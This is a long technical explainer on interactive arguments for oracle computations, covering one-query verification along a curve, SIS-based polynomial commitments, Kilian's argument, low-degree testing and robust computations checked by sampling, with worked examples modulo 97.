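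Short proofs in a single message become possible again if the cheating prover has limited computing power. In 2022, Chen, Chiesa and Spooner introduced the *low-degree random oracle model*, in which all parties can query a random low-degree extension of a random oracle. They constructed short arguments in this model for every NP computation that queries the oracle. Many researchers had expected short arguments to be impossible wherever PCPs are impossible, and Barbara and colleagues call this construction a counterexample. The construction is secure only if the cheating prover's running time and number of queries are both limited. Barbara and colleagues conjecture that no such argument is secure against a prover that makes few queries but has unlimited running time.

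## How can one query check every oracle answer at once?

When GKR handles oracle gates, the verifier makes one query for each level, because it reaches the levels one after another. The protocol of Chen and colleagues needs only one query for the whole computation, however many levels it has. The prover draws a curve through all the points where the computation queries the oracle, and the verifier queries the oracle at a random point on that curve.

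### A curve through the questions

Let the oracle be O(a, b) = ab modulo 97, which is the AND of a and b when both are bits. A computation queries it at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and accepts if at least two of the answers are 1. The true answers are 0, 0 and 1, so the computation rejects, but the prover claims that it accepts.

Number the questions z = 0, 1 and 2. Two polynomials give the coordinates of each question:

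G₁(z) = (3z − z²)/2 and G₂(z) = (z − 1)².

At z = 2, for instance, both equal 1, which gives the third question. At most other values of z, the point G(z) = (G₁(z), G₂(z)) is not a question that the computation could ask, but the oracle still has a value there. Along the whole curve, these values form a polynomial of degree 4,

F(z) = O(G(z)) = G₁(z) · G₂(z),

and its values at z = 0, 1 and 2 are the three answers.

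To make the computation accept, the prover has to use a different polynomial, F*, that contains a false answer. Once the prover has fixed F*, the verifier picks a random u, queries O at G(u) and compares the result with F*(u). If F* has degree at most 4, it agrees with F at no more than 4 of the 97 points, so the prover goes undetected with probability at most 4/97, or about 4.1%.

The prover can reach this limit with

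F*(z) = F(z) − 4(z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3)(z − 4).

This changes the first answer from 0 to 1, because −4 · 24 = −96, which is 1 modulo 97. F* still agrees with F at z = 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the verifier picks u = 10, then G(10) = (62, 81). The oracle returns 75 there, but F*(10) = 7, so the verifier rejects. A verifier that checked one of the three answers at random would miss the false one with probability 2/3.

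Any S questions lie on a curve of degree at most S − 1. If O has total degree d, then F has degree at most (S − 1)d.

The technique predates its use in AI safety. In *Sub-Constant Error Probabilistically Checkable Proof of Almost-Linear Size*, Moshkovitz and Raz (2006) improved an existing method, aggregation through curves. In *Interactive PCP*, Kalai and Raz studied proofs that a verifier can check by reading a single bit, with the help of a short interactive proof. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner trace the protocol that reduces many queries to one back to Kalai and Raz in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*.

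In the basic protocol, the verifier computes G itself, which requires all the questions, and the prover sends F in full. Neither step is practical for a long computation. With a million questions and d = 32, F can have about 32 million coefficients, or half a gigabyte if each takes 128 bits. If the questions are adaptive, the verifier can't list them without the earlier answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore have the prover commit to G and F without sending them.

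### Polynomial commitments

A polynomial commitment is a short string that binds the prover to one polynomial of limited degree. When the verifier later names a point u, the prover replies with a value v. The two then run a short interactive argument that the committed polynomial equals v at u, without the verifier ever seeing the coefficients.

The binding property depends on the *short integer solution* (SIS) problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. The task is to take a random matrix A with many more columns than rows and find a nonzero vector s of small integers such that As = 0 modulo some number q. Without the restriction to small integers, this would be routine linear algebra.

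In the simplest commitment based on SIS, the prover writes the polynomial's coefficients as a vector f of small integers, such as their binary digits, and sends c = Af modulo q. The vector c is short because A has few rows. If the prover could find a second vector f′ of small integers with Af′ = c modulo q, then A(f − f′) would be 0 modulo q, so f − f′ would solve the SIS problem.

Chen, Kalai and Xi use a more elaborate scheme from 2024, whose security depends on a structured version of SIS. For a polynomial of degree up to L, proving a value takes O(log L) rounds. The communication and the verifier's time grow only as a power of log L. In the example with a million questions, log₂ L is about 25 for F.

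### Kilian's argument

A prover could commit to questions that C would never ask, or to answers that would lead C to reject. The verifier therefore also needs evidence for this statement:

*The prover knows polynomials G and F that match the commitments, and C outputs 1 on input x if its i-th question is G(i) and the answer to it is F(i), for every i.*

The statement does not involve O, so anyone who has G and F can check it by running C and reading each answer from F. This makes it an ordinary NP statement with G and F as the witness, and the results that rule out short proofs for oracle computations do not apply. The verifier separately uses its single oracle query to test whether the answers in F match O's.

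To prove the statement, the parties use a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992. It starts from a PCP, the kind of long written proof that a verifier can spot-check. Harsha (2004), in *Robust PCPs of Proximity and Shorter PCPs*, notes that reading just 3 bits is enough for one such check. The PCP is too long to send, so Kilian's protocol works as follows:

1. The prover writes out the PCP and compresses it with a hash function, which turns any two strings into one short fingerprint. It hashes neighbouring blocks in pairs, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint remains. This structure is a *hash tree*, and the last fingerprint is its root.
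2. The prover sends the root.
3. The verifier picks random positions in the PCP.
4. The prover reveals the bits there, along with the fingerprints that the verifier needs to recompute the root from them.
5. The verifier recomputes the root and checks the revealed bits as the PCP prescribes.

For a tree with 2³⁰ (about a billion) blocks, each position takes 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes if each fingerprint has 256 bits. To change a bit after seeing the positions, a prover would have to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. A hash function is *collision-resistant* if nobody can feasibly do this. The map from f to Af has this property if SIS is hard, so the whole protocol can rely on the hardness of SIS.

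The prover must show that it knows a suitable G and F, because the verifier would learn almost nothing from their mere existence. A commitment is much shorter than the polynomial behind it, so many polynomials match the same string. Kilian's protocol is an *argument of knowledge*, which means that an efficient procedure can extract a suitable witness from any prover that convinces the verifier. The procedure runs the prover, records its replies, rewinds it to an earlier point and sends it different challenges. This procedure is used to prove security, and the actual verifier never rewinds the prover.

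### The protocol

Let S be the number of gates in C, which is also an upper bound on the number of questions. The protocol of Theorem 5.4 has five steps:

1. A setup procedure publishes parameters for the commitments and for Kilian's argument.
2. The prover runs C with oracle O on input x and records every question and answer. It constructs a polynomial G through the questions and the polynomial F(z) = O(G(z)). It then sends commitments to both.
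3. The parties run Kilian's argument for the statement above.
4. The verifier sends a random field element u. The prover replies with two values, v_G and v_F, and proves that the committed polynomials take these values at u.
5. The verifier queries O at v_G. It accepts if the answer is v_F and all the earlier checks succeeded.

In the small example with u = 10, an honest prover would reveal (62, 81) as v_G and 75 as v_F. The verifier would then query O at (62, 81) without having seen any of the three questions.

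### Why a false claim fails

Suppose C rejects x when it receives O's true answers, and consider any polynomial-time cheating prover. The soundness proof rewinds this prover to just after it sent the commitments and extracts two polynomials, G* and F*, from Kilian's argument. Except with negligible probability (smaller than one over any polynomial in the security parameter λ), the verifier accepts only if G* and F* match the commitments and C outputs 1 with them. In that case, G* has degree at most S and F* has degree at most S · d.

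Suppose first that F* and O(G*) are different polynomials. Both have degree at most S · d, so they agree at no more than S · d points. The verifier picks u after the prover has committed, so u is one of these points with probability at most S · d/|F|. At any other u, F*(u) differs from O(G*(u)), and the final check fails unless the prover reports a false value for at least one of the two polynomials. A prover that could prove a false value would break the commitment scheme, since it could also compute and prove the true value.

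Now suppose that F* and O(G*) are the same polynomial. Then every answer in F* is O's true answer to the corresponding question in G*. Kilian's argument has established that C produces these questions if it receives these answers. The first question depends only on x, so C really produces it, and its answer is correct. The second question depends only on x and the first answer, so C really produces it too, and the same reasoning applies to every later question. C with the real oracle therefore outputs 1, which contradicts the assumption that the claim is false.

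Because of this last step, adaptive questions require no extra queries. In the "delivery" example, the prover answered the first question falsely and the misleading question that followed truthfully. With a committed curve, the false first answer makes F* differ from O(G*) at almost every point, so the verifier can detect it without knowing where in the chain it occurred.

For a million gates, an oracle of total degree 32 and a field with 2¹²⁸ elements,

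S · d/|F| = 10⁶ · 32/2¹²⁸,

which is less than 1 in 10³¹. A cheating prover's best chance is then to break the cryptography.

### What the protocol costs

Let n be the length of the input x, and m the maximum number of bits in a question. Chen, Kalai and Xi prove these bounds:

| Resource | Cost |
|---|---|
| Verifier's oracle queries | 1 |
| Rounds | O(log n) |
| Communication | poly(λ) · m |
| Verifier time | poly(λ) · (n + m) |
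| Prover time | poly(λ, S) |

The theorem assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves SIS. The number of gates in C must be polynomial in n, and a program with logarithmic memory must be able to write C out. The oracle's degree must also be polynomial in n, the field must have at least 2^λ elements, and the parties must be able to query O at any field point.

The circuit's depth does not appear in the table. In GKR, the prover sends about 45 million messages for a chain of 15 million layers with two gates each. In Theorem 5.4, Kilian's argument takes a constant number of rounds, and the O(log n) comes from proving the values of the committed polynomials. The verifier gives up soundness against provers with unlimited computing power.

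The honest prover also makes oracle queries that the verifier never sees. To construct F, it needs F's values at up to (S − 1)d + 1 points, but the answers to C's questions give only S of them. In the small example it needs five values and has three, so it must also query the oracle at G(3) = (0, 4) and G(4) = (95, 9), where the answers are 0 and 79. With a million questions and d = 32, the prover makes about 31 million extra queries, nearly all at non-Boolean points, so an honest prover that could only answer real questions could not run the protocol.

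Chen, Kalai and Xi do not report an implementation, and they list efficient implementation among their open problems. The factor poly(λ) could be large. In step 3, the prover must write a PCP for a computation that includes all of C and a check of both commitments, which are polynomials with millions of coefficients. The theorem is most useful where avoiding one oracle query justifies almost any amount of computing.

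### A problem with the definition of degree

Theorem 5.4 applies to oracles of low degree. Under Definition 5.1 in the paper, an oracle has degree d(n) if, for every n, a polynomial P of degree d(n) over a finite field gives the oracle's answers to all questions of at most n bits. Since the definition encodes each question as a single field element, P has only one variable, which rules out almost every yes-or-no oracle. The following argument was worked out for this explanation and does not come from the paper.

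A non-constant P of degree d takes each of the values 0 and 1 at most d times. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of at most n bits, including the empty one, so d must be at least 2ⁿ. For questions of up to 20 bits, d must be at least 1,048,576. This holds for any encoding that maps different questions to different field elements.

The theorem requires d(n) to be polynomial in n, and 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial. Read literally, the theorem therefore covers only two oracles, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1.

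The easiest fix is to give each bit of the question its own variable, as in the example O(a, b) = ab and the paper's database example. Any yes-or-no function of m bits then has an extension of total degree at most m. The prover commits to m polynomials G₁, …, G_m, and the verifier's query consists of m field elements. F still has one variable and degree at most S · d, so the soundness proof still works. The bounds in the table keep their form because the field no longer needs a separate element for each question, so λ bits per element are enough. The calculation with d = 32 applies to this version when questions have 32 bits and the oracle is multilinear.

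A second repair keeps one variable but allows longer answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi remark that their protocols extend easily to oracles that output several bits. If each b-bit answer corresponds to one field element, a non-constant P of degree d can give the same answer to at most d questions, so d is at least (2^(n+1) − 1)/2^b. For questions of up to 20 bits and 8-bit answers, that minimum is still 8,192. If the answers may be arbitrary field elements, the restriction disappears; for example, P(z) = z + 1 has degree 1 and gives every question a different answer.

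Any d + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree d in one variable. With d = 32, 33 answers are enough to calculate all the others, so the oracle contains very little information. A multilinear polynomial in 32 variables, however, has more than four billion coefficients, which can be chosen freely. A low-degree oracle therefore needs several variables to represent something like a large database.

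### Random low-degree oracles in cryptography

Cryptographers have also used the query curve in trying to attach a short proof to a long-running computation and update the proof at every step. When several parties pass such a computation along, this is called *proof-carrying data*. Each update has to prove that the previous proof passed its check, and in the most convenient proof systems, this check queries a hash function that stands in for a random oracle. In 2022, nobody knew whether short arguments exist for computations that query a random oracle. Barbara and colleagues later proved that some of these computations have no short arguments.

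Chen, Chiesa and Spooner avoid this obstacle by replacing the random oracle with a random low-degree polynomial. As in Theorem 5.4, their construction first proves that a computation accepts with certain oracle answers, and then tests these answers along a curve. Unlike in Theorem 5.4, the verifier postpones the query. It stores the point G(u) and the claimed value F(u), and the next curve passes through this point as well as the new questions, so one test at the end checks all the answers.

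Their proof must also be a single message, so the verifier cannot send u. The prover instead commits to the questions and F, and takes u to be the oracle's answer to this commitment. If it changes F to suit u, the commitment changes, and so does u. But u is now an oracle answer that also has to be checked, so the verifier stores two points with their claimed values instead of one.

The polynomial structure makes this harder to prove secure. An attacker may learn the oracle's answer to the commitment without asking for it, by querying enough other points on a curve through it. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner show that an attacker who makes t queries succeeds in finding a false F that passes with probability at most about

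√(t · d · deg G/|F|),

ignoring constants and the chance of breaking the commitment. With 2⁴⁰ queries, a curve of degree one million, d = 32 and |F| = 2¹²⁸, this is about 3 in 10¹⁰. The interactive protocol's bound for similar parameters is below 1 in 10³¹, so the single-message version needs a larger field for the same security.

The main difficulty is building such an oracle. A trusted party or a tamper-proof hardware device could simulate it, since either could efficiently generate the values of a random polynomial as queries come in. A software version would have to be public code that computes a low-degree polynomial and still looks random. One could arithmetize the circuit of an ordinary hash function, but the degree can double with every layer. Widely used hash functions range in depth from 25 to about 3,000, so even the shallowest would give a degree of about 2²⁵, or 34 million. The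 resources needed for the proof grow in proportion to this degree.

Chen, Chiesa and colleagues (2023), in *Proof-Carrying Data From Arithmetized Random Oracles*, found a way to keep the degree low. They leave the hash function H as it is and arithmetize a formula that checks it. The formula takes an input x, a claimed output y and a list z of the values on all the wires inside the circuit, and it is true if H(x) = y and the wire values are correct. Each gate requires only a small local check, so the polynomial's degree grows with the number of gates in H and not exponentially with its depth. The *arithmetized random oracle model* has three oracles to represent this:

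- a random oracle, which stands for H;
- a witness oracle, which returns the wire values for an input;
- a random low-degree extension of the function that is 1 when x, y and z are consistent and 0 otherwise.

To verify that the first oracle returns y on x, one queries the third oracle at (x, y, z) and checks that it returns 1. The query curve can then combine many of these checks.

The extension must have degree at least 2 in each variable. If it were multilinear, one query could sum its values over all Boolean settings of the chosen variables, as Juma and colleagues observed. To find an input x with a given output y, an attacker could fix the first bit of x to 0 and use one query to count the solutions. If there were none, the first bit would have to be 1. By repeating this for each bit, the attacker would find a 256-bit input in about 256 queries, although a hash function is supposed to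 make this infeasible. Polynomials from real hash functions have degree at least 2 in each variable anyway, because every wire appears in at least two of the local checks.

The 2023 construction can also extend a chain of proofs to any length. The security proof for the earlier construction applies a rewinding procedure recursively at every step. If each application squares the running time, ten steps raise it to the 1,024th power, so the guarantee holds only for a fixed number of steps. In the arithmetized model, an extractor can read the witness from the prover's queries to the random oracle, without rewinding.

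| | Oracle | Result | Source of the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kalai and Xi | Any low-degree polynomial | Interactive argument with one query | Assumed |
| Chen, Chiesa and Spooner | Random low-degree polynomial | Single-message argument | Trusted party or hardware |
| Chen, Chiesa and colleagues | Random oracle with an extension of its checking function | Single-message argument, proof chains of any length | Hash function and its checking formula |

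The software version of the arithmetized oracle is still heuristic. In the model, the extension is chosen at random from the polynomials that agree with the checking function at Boolean points, but the circuit of a real hash function fixes one polynomial. Chen, Chiesa and colleagues assume that attackers cannot exploit this difference. They show that some such assumption is necessary, because an attacker who could choose the extension could again search for inputs one bit at a time, even at higher degrees.

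Cryptographers can choose an oracle whose circuit they know and use that circuit to compute the oracle's values at non-Boolean points. Someone who delegates the review of a contract has no circuit for the lawyers' judgments, so Theorem 5.4 assumes that these values are available.

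## Who can answer queries at non-Boolean points?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the oracle in Theorem 5.4 might be a database, such as the web. Someone then has to compute the database's extension at non-Boolean points, and the verifier needs a reason to trust the values.

### What one value costs

*A Note on Efficient Computation of the Multilinear Extension* (Rothblum, 2024) gives a method for evaluating the multilinear extension of a table of 2^m entries at one point. The method uses exactly 2^(m+1) multiplications and 2^m additions, and stores only about m field elements. For a database of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) bits and its multilinear extension f̃ modulo p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is 2,097,152 multiplications and 1,048,576 additions, which take about three milliseconds at a billion operations a second. For the same database, earlier methods needed either about 20 million multiplications or enough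 memory for a million weights.

The arithmetic therefore takes little computation, but the verifier has to read the whole database, since every entry almost certainly has a nonzero weight at a random point. If the computation looks up 1,000 records, a verifier that computes its own answer to the "single query" makes more than a million lookups, compared with 1,000 for rerunning the computation.

The prover is better placed to answer these queries because it already has the data. With 1,000 lookups and an oracle of total degree 20, it needs about 19,000 values at points that are not lookups. At three million operations each, this takes about 60 billion operations, or a minute of computing.

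### One pass and a secret point

A verifier that has seen all the data once can avoid rereading them. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) considers someone who uploads records to a cloud service and keeps no copy. Before the upload, the owner picks a secret random point r. As the records go past, the owner keeps a running total that ends up equal to f̃(r). An update that adds δ to entry i adds δ · χᵢ(r) to the total, where χᵢ(r) is the entry's weight. For 2²⁰ entries, the owner stores the 20 coordinates of r and the total, which take 168 bytes.

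In the earlier example modulo 97, the answers to questions 00, 01, 10 and 11 had the weights 74, 14, 4 and 6 at the point (10, 20). Suppose the owner uploads a 1 for question 11, then for 00, then for 10. The total becomes 6, then 80, then 84. If the answer to 01 later changes from 0 to 1, the owner adds 14 and gets 98, which is 1 modulo 97. The order of the updates doesn't affect the final total.

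When the owner later asks a question about the data, the two parties run sum-check with the coordinates of r as the challenges. The final check then needs only the stored value. Cormode and colleagues study, among other questions, the sum of the squares of all entries, which a database uses to work out how large a table becomes when joined with itself. The owner can't keep a running value of the extension of the squares, because the change in a square depends on the old entry. But f̃² also equals the squared entries at every Boolean point and has degree only 2 in each variable, so the owner can run sum-check on f̃² and square the stored value at the end.

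In their experiments, which also used arithmetic modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the verifier processed about 21 million updates a second on one processor core. Checking a proof took less than a millisecond, and neither the verifier's memory nor the proof exceeded a kilobyte, even for gigabytes of data. The verifier rejected every proof that the experimenters had altered or computed from slightly different data.

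The stored value does not fit Theorem 5.4 directly. There, the query goes to a point z on the prover's curve, which nobody can predict during the upload. One more sum-check closes the gap, although Chen and colleagues do not describe this step. The claim f̃(z) = v is the same as

v = Σ χ_b(z) · f̃(b),

where b runs over all 20-bit strings. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about f̃(r) in 20 rounds and adds at most 40/p to the soundness error.

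A secret point works for only one conversation, because sum-check reveals its coordinates and is not sound against a prover that already knows the challenges. Cormode and colleagues offer two partial remedies. The owner can ask several questions in parallel, round by round, with the same r, provided that no question depends on the answer to another. The owner can also prepare several independent points during the upload. A thousand points for 2²⁰ entries would take 168 kilobytes and, at the measured speed, about 50 seconds. Once they are used up, the owner must reread all the data to make more.

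This problem doesn't arise in protocols where the prover sends a single message and the verifier sends nothing, because the prover learns nothing about r. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011), in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, point out that the verifier can then use the same randomness for many questions, such as searches for different patterns in one text. But these proofs are longer. To look up one of n stored bits, the verifier's memory multiplied by the length of the proof must be at least proportional to n. For 2²⁰ bits, an even split means about a thousand words of memory and a thousand words of proof, instead of a few dozen of each. The prover could also learn something about r if it found out which proofs the verifier had rejected. Reusable schemes that remained secure even then existed in 2011, but they relied on computing with encrypted data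 and were far too slow to use.

An owner who sees every change to the data can easily keep track of them, since each change takes one multiplication by a weight and one addition per stored point. Overwriting a record is harder because the owner needs the difference between the new value and the old one, but no longer has the old one. The owner can ask the cloud for the old value, but checking the answer uses up a secret point.

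### Relying on someone else

A verifier that never saw the data could ask a trusted server to compute each value of the extension. For a computation with 1,000 lookups, the server should simply answer the lookups instead, because computing even one extension value requires reading the whole table. Asking for extension values makes sense only when the computation makes a great many lookups or the verifier can exchange only a few messages. One advantage is that the server runs the same short program for every computation, and that program is easier to audit than a general computing service.

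Several parties can also answer a query together. An extension's value is a weighted sum of the data, so in *The Power of Distributed Verifiers in Interactive Proofs* (2018), each party in a network can compute the contribution of its own part and pass the subtotal up a tree. If 16 parties held 65,536 entries each, each would contribute one field element to the total, and a single wrong subtotal would make the total wrong.

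Someone who has read the database can publish a commitment to its extension, and an untrusted prover can then supply values with proofs that they match the commitment. Trust is needed only when the commitment is made, and anyone else who has the data can check it by recomputing it. The prover can't publish the commitment itself, because that would bind it to a single table that might not be the right one.

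With a trusted commitment, however, the verifier may not need a low-degree oracle. Suppose the trusted party publishes the root of a hash tree over the 2²⁰ entries. The prover can then use Kilian's argument to show that it knows entries that match this root and make C output 1 on x. This statement does not involve an oracle, so the verifier makes no queries at field points. Theorem 5.4 is more useful when somebody can answer queries at field points but nobody has committed to the data.

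Both trusted third parties and limits on the prover's computing power are strong assumptions in the view of Sahraei, Maddah-Ali and Avestimehr (2019), in *Interactive Verifiable Polynomial Evaluation*. Their verifier relies on its own preparation instead. The protocol works for polynomials in one variable, so a database of 2²⁰ entries becomes a polynomial f with about a million coefficients. With one choice of settings, checking a claimed value f(x) goes as follows:

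1. The prover splits the coefficients into 32 groups by taking every 32nd one, and sends the value of each group's polynomial. The verifier checks that these values combine to give f(x).
2. The verifier picks one of 64 challenges at random. The challenge determines a mixture of the 32 polynomials, which has only 1/32 as many coefficients as f.
3. The parties repeat this three more times, until the mixture is a constant.

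This constant combines the original coefficients, so computing it from scratch could take as long as evaluating f. But four challenges with 64 options each allow only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible constants, and the verifier has computed them all in advance. It looks up the right one and compares it with the claimed value. A false claim stays false through each round with probability at least 33/64, so one run catches it with probability at least 7%, and 63 runs raise this to 99%. The look-up table is 16 times as large as the data, so the method suits a verifier that has little time but plenty of memory.

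| Who supplies the value | What the verifier relies on | Number of uses | When one entry changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier, by reading everything | Nothing else | One per pass | The next pass includes it |
| The verifier, from a secret point | Having seen every update, and secrecy | One conversation per point | One new term per stored point |
| A trusted server | Every answer being honest | Unlimited | The server updates its table |
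| The prover, under a trusted commitment | One honest commitment, and a hard problem | Unlimited | A trusted party recomputes 20 fingerprints in the hash tree |
| The prover, checked against a look-up table | The verifier's own preparation | Unlimited | About 1.2 million stored constants change |

### Testing whether an oracle is low-degree

Sometimes the verifier can query an oracle at field points but must rely on the provider's claim that the answers come from a low-degree polynomial. A bug in the provider's software may make the answers wrong at some points. The verifier can't check all the answers, but it can check whether a few of them are consistent with a low-degree polynomial.

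Suppose the oracle f is meant to be a polynomial of total degree at most 3, in any number of variables, modulo a large prime. Pick a random point z and a random direction h. Along the line z, z + h, z + 2h and so on, such a polynomial becomes a polynomial of degree at most 3 in one variable, which always satisfies

f(z) − 4f(z + h) + 6f(z + 2h) − 4f(z + 3h) + f(z + 4h) = 0.

For the cubes 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64, this gives 0 − 4 + 48 − 108 + 64 = 0. If the oracle returned 28 instead of 27, the result would be −4 and the test would fail.

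Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan analysed this test in the 1990s. Let d be the degree and δ the probability that the test fails. If δ is at most 1/(2(d + 2)²), some polynomial of total degree at most d agrees with the oracle on all but a fraction 2δ of the points. For d = 3, δ must be at most 2%.

The proof constructs a polynomial g by taking g(z) to be the most common prediction of the value at z, where each direction h gives the prediction 4f(z + h) − 6f(z + 2h) + 4f(z + 3h) − f(z + 4h). Wherever f(z) differs from g(z), at least half of the directions fail the test, so f and g differ on at most a fraction 2δ of points. Two random directions from the same point give the same prediction with probability at least 1 − 8δ. The proof of this bound arranges points in a grid, with one direction along the rows and the other along the columns. The two predictions can differ only if one of eight random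 lines in the grid fails the test.

It remains to show that g passes the test on every line. Given any line, we draw a random grid through its five points. Each of the five values of g differs from its prediction with probability at most 8δ, and each of four further lines fails with probability at most δ. The probability of any error is therefore at most 44δ, which is 88% when δ is 2%. So at least one grid has no errors, and in that grid the equation for g follows from the others. Whether g satisfies the equation doesn't depend on the grid, so the equation holds. A function that passes on every line is a polynomial of total degree at most 3.

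To be confident that at most 1% of the answers are wrong, the verifier needs evidence that δ is at most 0.5%. If δ is larger, the oracle passes 919 independent tests with probability below 1%. These tests take 4,595 queries, and the verifier has to run them only once if the oracle never changes.

The condition on δ becomes stricter as the degree rises. For the 20-variable database, with total degree 20, δ must be at most 1/968. Later researchers removed this dependence on the degree for large enough fields by using tests that compare the oracle with a polynomial on a whole line. In 1997 Arora and Sudan, and separately Raz and Safra, showed that an oracle which passes only a small fraction of such tests must still agree with some low-degree polynomial on roughly that fraction of points. Agreement on so few points matters for constructing PCPs, but it would not let the verifier here correct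 a wrong answer.

### Correcting wrong answers along a line

Once the verifier has confirmed that the oracle is close to a polynomial P of degree 3, it can recover P's value at any point z, even one where the oracle is wrong. It picks a random direction h, queries z + h, z + 2h, z + 3h and z + 4h, and computes a prediction for P(z) from the four answers. Each of the four points is uniformly random on its own. If 1% of all the oracle's answers are wrong, at least one of these four is wrong with probability at most 4%, so the verifier recovers P(z) with probability at least 96%.

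For instance, an oracle should return z³ modulo 97 but wrongly returns 0 at z = 5. With h = 10, the verifier queries 15, 25, 35 and 45 and receives 77, 8, 1 and 42. The prediction is

4 · 77 − 6 · 8 + 4 · 1 − 42 = 222,

which is 28 modulo 97. This is the correct value, since 5³ = 125.

Taking the majority result from five independent directions requires 20 queries and gives a wrong answer with probability below 0.1%. In general, a polynomial of total degree d needs d + 1 queries per direction, so the 20-variable database needs 21. With 1% of answers wrong, a single direction succeeds with probability at least 79%. Above an error rate of 1/42, or about 2.4%, this calculation no longer guarantees that most directions give the right value.

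The same procedure would let Theorem 5.4 tolerate an imperfect oracle. The prover chooses the curve, so it might try to steer the verifier's query toward points where the oracle is wrong. If the verifier instead queries several points on a random line through the original point, the prover can't predict which points those will be.

### What the tests cannot show

A 1% error rate is measured over all the field points, and the database entries occupy only the Boolean ones. With 20 variables modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, about one point in 2¹²⁰⁰ is Boolean, so an oracle could answer every real lookup incorrectly and still pass the tests almost every time. The verifier should therefore use random lines to recover the answers to real lookups as well.

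Even then, it recovers the values of the nearby polynomial, which may be the wrong one, because the tests compare the oracle's answers only with one another and not with the data. An oracle that always returns 0 passes every test. If the provider deletes a record and computes the extension of what remains, every test also passes, since the answers still come from a low-degree polynomial.

The verifier can use one trusted value to check that the polynomial near the oracle is f̃. Suppose it kept f̃(r) for a secret random point r when it uploaded the data. If the nearby polynomial is not f̃, the two agree at r with probability at most 20/p. The verifier can recover the nearby polynomial's value at r by querying the oracle along a random line through r, then compare it with the stored value. If they match, the verifier can rely on that polynomial for all later queries, and r no longer has to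 be secret.

All of this assumes the oracle is a fixed function. A dishonest provider could answer correctly until the comparison is over and then switch to a different table. To prevent this, the verifier can require a commitment to the polynomial before revealing anything about r. The provider can make this commitment itself, because the comparison at r would expose a commitment to the wrong table.

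Nobody has a value to compare with for the live web, because nobody sees every change to every page. The verifier could have someone process a saved copy in one pass, but the verifier would then be checking claims about the copy rather than the live web.

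## What can be done when the oracle has no such structure?

The one-query protocol of Theorem 5.4 does not apply to the live web, because nobody can answer queries about it at non-Boolean points. A weak verifier can still check long computations with few ordinary queries if a small share of wrong answers would not change the output, or if a second prover points out errors.

### Computations that tolerate a few wrong answers

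Suppose a company wants to know whether most of a million customer messages are complaints. People judge whether each message is a complaint, and the procedure C outputs 1 if more than half of the answers are yes. If the true share is always above 51% or below 49%, altering 1% of the answers cannot change the output.

Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if, on every input x, its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The complaints procedure is 0.01-robust, but it would not be if a single batch of messages had a share of 50.1%, because the definition covers every input.

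When the queries are nonadaptive, one can compare two lists of questions and answers by counting the entries where they differ. Adaptive queries make this count misleading. In the "delivery" example, a false answer about the meaning of the word leads the procedure to ask about the carrier instead of the warehouse. The list then differs from the true one in two places, although only one answer is false. In a longer procedure, one early error could change every later entry.

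Chen and colleagues therefore define closeness by rerunning the computation level by level:

1. Take the true questions and answers of level 1 and change some of them.
2. Work out which questions C would ask at level 2 after those changes, get O's true answers to them, and again change some entries.
3. Continue in this way to the last level.

The resulting list is *ε-close* to the true one if the total number of changes is at most εℓ, where ℓ is the number of oracle gates. A circuit is *ε-robust* if it gives the same output for every ε-close list. This is a strong requirement for adaptive computations, because a wrong answer that changes every later step still counts as one change, and the output must stay the same. For instance, a literature review is robust only if it would reach the same conclusion after a wrong result from its opening search.

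### Commit first, then spot-check

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.10 gives an argument for robust computations with any oracle. Like Theorem 5.4, it combines a commitment with Kilian's argument, but the prover commits to a plain list instead of a polynomial:

1. The prover runs C with O, writes down all ℓ questions and answers, and sends the root of a hash tree over this list.
2. It uses Kilian's argument to prove that it knows a list with this root, that C would ask exactly these questions if it received these answers, and that C would then output 1.
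3. The verifier picks q = 2/ε positions at random. The prover reveals the entries there, and the verifier puts each of those questions to O.
4. The verifier accepts if every answer matches.

Suppose the claim is false. Kilian's argument ties each question in the list to the answers before it, so the list can depart from an honest run only through false answers. If at most εℓ answers were false, the list would be ε-close to the true one, and robustness would make C output 0. But C outputs 1 with this list, so more than εℓ of its answers must be false. The verifier's sample misses all of them with probability at most

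(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < 1/e² ≈ 13.5%.

For ε = 0.01, the verifier makes 200 queries, whether the computation makes a million or a billion. Chen and colleagues state the soundness error as 1/2, which is loose enough to include the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. With 459 queries, the chance of missing every false answer falls below 1%.

A verifier could also estimate the share of complaints without a prover, by sampling messages. To tell 51% from 49% with a similar chance of error, it would need about 3,000 answers. With a prover, 200 are enough, because the prover has committed to an answer for every message and the verifier can reject after a single mismatch. The prover helps even more with adaptive computations, where later questions depend on earlier answers and the verifier cannot sample them alone.

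The spot checks may well miss a single false answer early in a chain. The verifier in Theorem 5.4 would catch it, but this one relies on robustness to make it harmless. In exchange, the oracle only has to answer real questions, and the honest prover needs only the answers to C's queries.

### When robustness saves nothing

The number of queries rises as ε falls. With ℓ = 1,000,000 oracle gates, ε = 0.1% takes 2,000 queries. At ε = 1/ℓ, the formula gives 2ℓ, or two million, twice as many as rerunning the computation. The protocol saves queries only when ε is above 2/ℓ. When ε is below 1/ℓ, every computation counts as robust because the definition allows no changes. The parity of ℓ answers is not 1/ℓ-robust, since changing one answer reverses it. Theorem 4.10 therefore does not contradict the proof that parity needs many queries.

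The contract has the same problem as parity, because one changed answer can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest making such tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people.

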